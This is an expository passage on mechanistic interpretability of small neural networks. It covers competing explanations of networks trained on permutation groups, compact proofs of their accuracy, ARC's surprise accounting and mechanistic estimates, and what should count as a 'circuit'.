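Addition modulo $p$ is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set in which every step can be undone. Another group operation combines two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects by doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order usually matters.

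Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that small networks trained on this task represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as a modular adder combines angles. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued instead that each neuron responds to sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth place. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both explanations had identified real structure in the networks, but neither had explained how the neurons work together.

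In their account, a typical circuit uses five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement permutes these points. The circuit has neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. This explains why a neuron's weights come from a single type of matrix and are constant on cosets. It also makes the idealised circuit symmetric, so if it combines one pair of rearrangements correctly, it combines all 14,400 pairs correctly. The Clock has the same property, but the Pizza does not, because its scores also depend on $a-b$.

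Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used the symmetry to build a compact proof.

1. Construct an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the right answer's lead in the idealised network, which takes a single run.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, for each pair.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of them right.

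The researchers trained 100 networks, all of which were perfectly accurate. Trying every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and the compact proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but roughly zero for about half. These failures led the researchers to inspect the networks, and they found that their explanation was wrong about many of them. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others a direction that should have been the same for all the neurons in a circuit varied.

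A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with causal interventions, so Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these on a network where they knew the account could not hold. The results were in the same direction as before, so the interventions could not be used to distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one for this task.

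A failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation than a successful proof is for it, because whoever turns the informal explanation into a program may assume the worst case where a cleverer argument was available. The coset account makes true and useful observations about the neurons even though its guarantee is zero.

### Estimating the accuracy instead of proving it

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, regards proof as too strict a standard for large networks. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) compares the problem to the digits of π. Nobody can prove that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious estimate unless someone finds a pattern. The Center proposes treating networks the same way, by assuming that errors are unrelated unless there is evidence otherwise. For the networks that find the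 largest of four numbers, this method gave estimates much closer to their true accuracy than the proven guarantees were.

An estimate can be right by luck, so the Center also needed a way to grade the reasoning behind it. In surprise accounting,

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation},$$

with both terms in bits. The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once they are known.

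The Center's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, this result carries 256 bits of surprise, the same as 256 coin flips that all come up heads. Noting that the last gate is an OR gate takes 1 bit of explanation and reduces the surprise to about 106 bits, because an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other half. Checking this gate by gate brings the explanation to 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because a statement or its negation is always true.

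By the same accounting, a network that gets all 3,481 sums modulo 59 right has about 20,500 bits of surprise to explain. Suppose each of 512 neurons has an output phase that is twice its input phase to within a sixty-fourth of a circle (6 bits), and the same frequency, out of 29, at both ends (about 5 bits). These coincidences add up to about 5,600 bits. If they were enough to deduce that the network always gives the right answer, they would remove nearly three quarters of the surprise. Unlike the description length of a program, this total includes only the properties the weights must have for the network to add. A lookup table can also be an acceptable explanation by this measure, provided that no other explanation has a lower total.

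### A network with 432 parameters

In *AlgZoo*, a post for the Center, Hilton (2026) used these ideas to define an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its loss. Researchers deduce a mechanistic estimate from the network's structure instead of running the network on examples. They fully understand a network if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

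Hilton's more practical standard compares the error of an estimate with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. This standard is demanding. If a network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 10,000 random tests will typically estimate its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. A deduction that uses as much computation as those tests has to come at least as close, on average over many similar networks.

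The post presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that the Center's researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters, handles lists of three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. They also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that handles lists of ten, but did not fully understand it.

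They did understand some of its parts. Two of its 16 neurons, with activations $u$ and $v$, receive almost nothing from the others and follow these rules closely when the next number $x$ arrives:

$$u_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\,u+v), \qquad v_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\,x-u-v).$$

The new sum $u+v$ is the larger of the old sum and $x$, so the two neurons together track the largest positive number so far. Three more neurons build on this pair to track the maximum with one of the numbers left out. The researchers used the same idea to design by hand a larger network that was right 99 per cent of the time. But they could not deduce from these parts why the trained network is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They had analysed the 32-parameter network by examining the possible cases in groups, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list.

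Progress since then has mostly concerned untrained networks, whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such networks by calculating how the statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. In networks 256 neurons wide, and with the same amount of computation, the method's error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling. Trained networks remain an open problem because training gives the weights a structure that the method does not take into account.

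In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a contest to improve these methods for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the same task for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". Hilton still presented the small trained networks as uninterpreted in a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026).

### Should "circuit" require this much?

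The case for a demanding standard is that the unexplained part of a network can matter. Yip and colleagues point out that an MLP layer nobody has analysed leaves many ways for a network to behave unexpectedly, which makes it hard to detect anomalies or guarantee anything about the worst case. Their own results support this, since anyone relying on the Pizza formula before they explained the second wave would have mispredicted which sums were vulnerable.

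However, all these standards apply to explanations of a whole network's performance, and a circuit may be only part of the network. The two neurons that track the largest number form a circuit by any ordinary use of the word. Their connections are known, and anyone can check that their rule follows from their weights. But explaining them would not help guarantee the network's accuracy until someone had also explained the remaining neurons. If "circuit" required a full account of the network, this pair would not qualify, and researchers would have no word for a part they understand in a network they have not fully explained.

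A good guarantee of accuracy does not establish a circuit either. A researcher can get one by trying every input, without understanding how the network works, and even a compact proof may depend on a symmetry of the scores without showing which neurons produce it. The guarantee also covers only how often the network is right, so a researcher could not use it to predict which wrong answers the network would give.

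It is therefore reasonable to call the neurons of one frequency in Yip and colleagues' network an addition circuit, or part of one, because their inputs, weights and outputs fit a stated computation with little remaining error. Calling the network "fully reverse engineered" would be a claim about the rest of it too. Yip and colleagues do not make that claim, and they list bounding the error of the complete output as future work.
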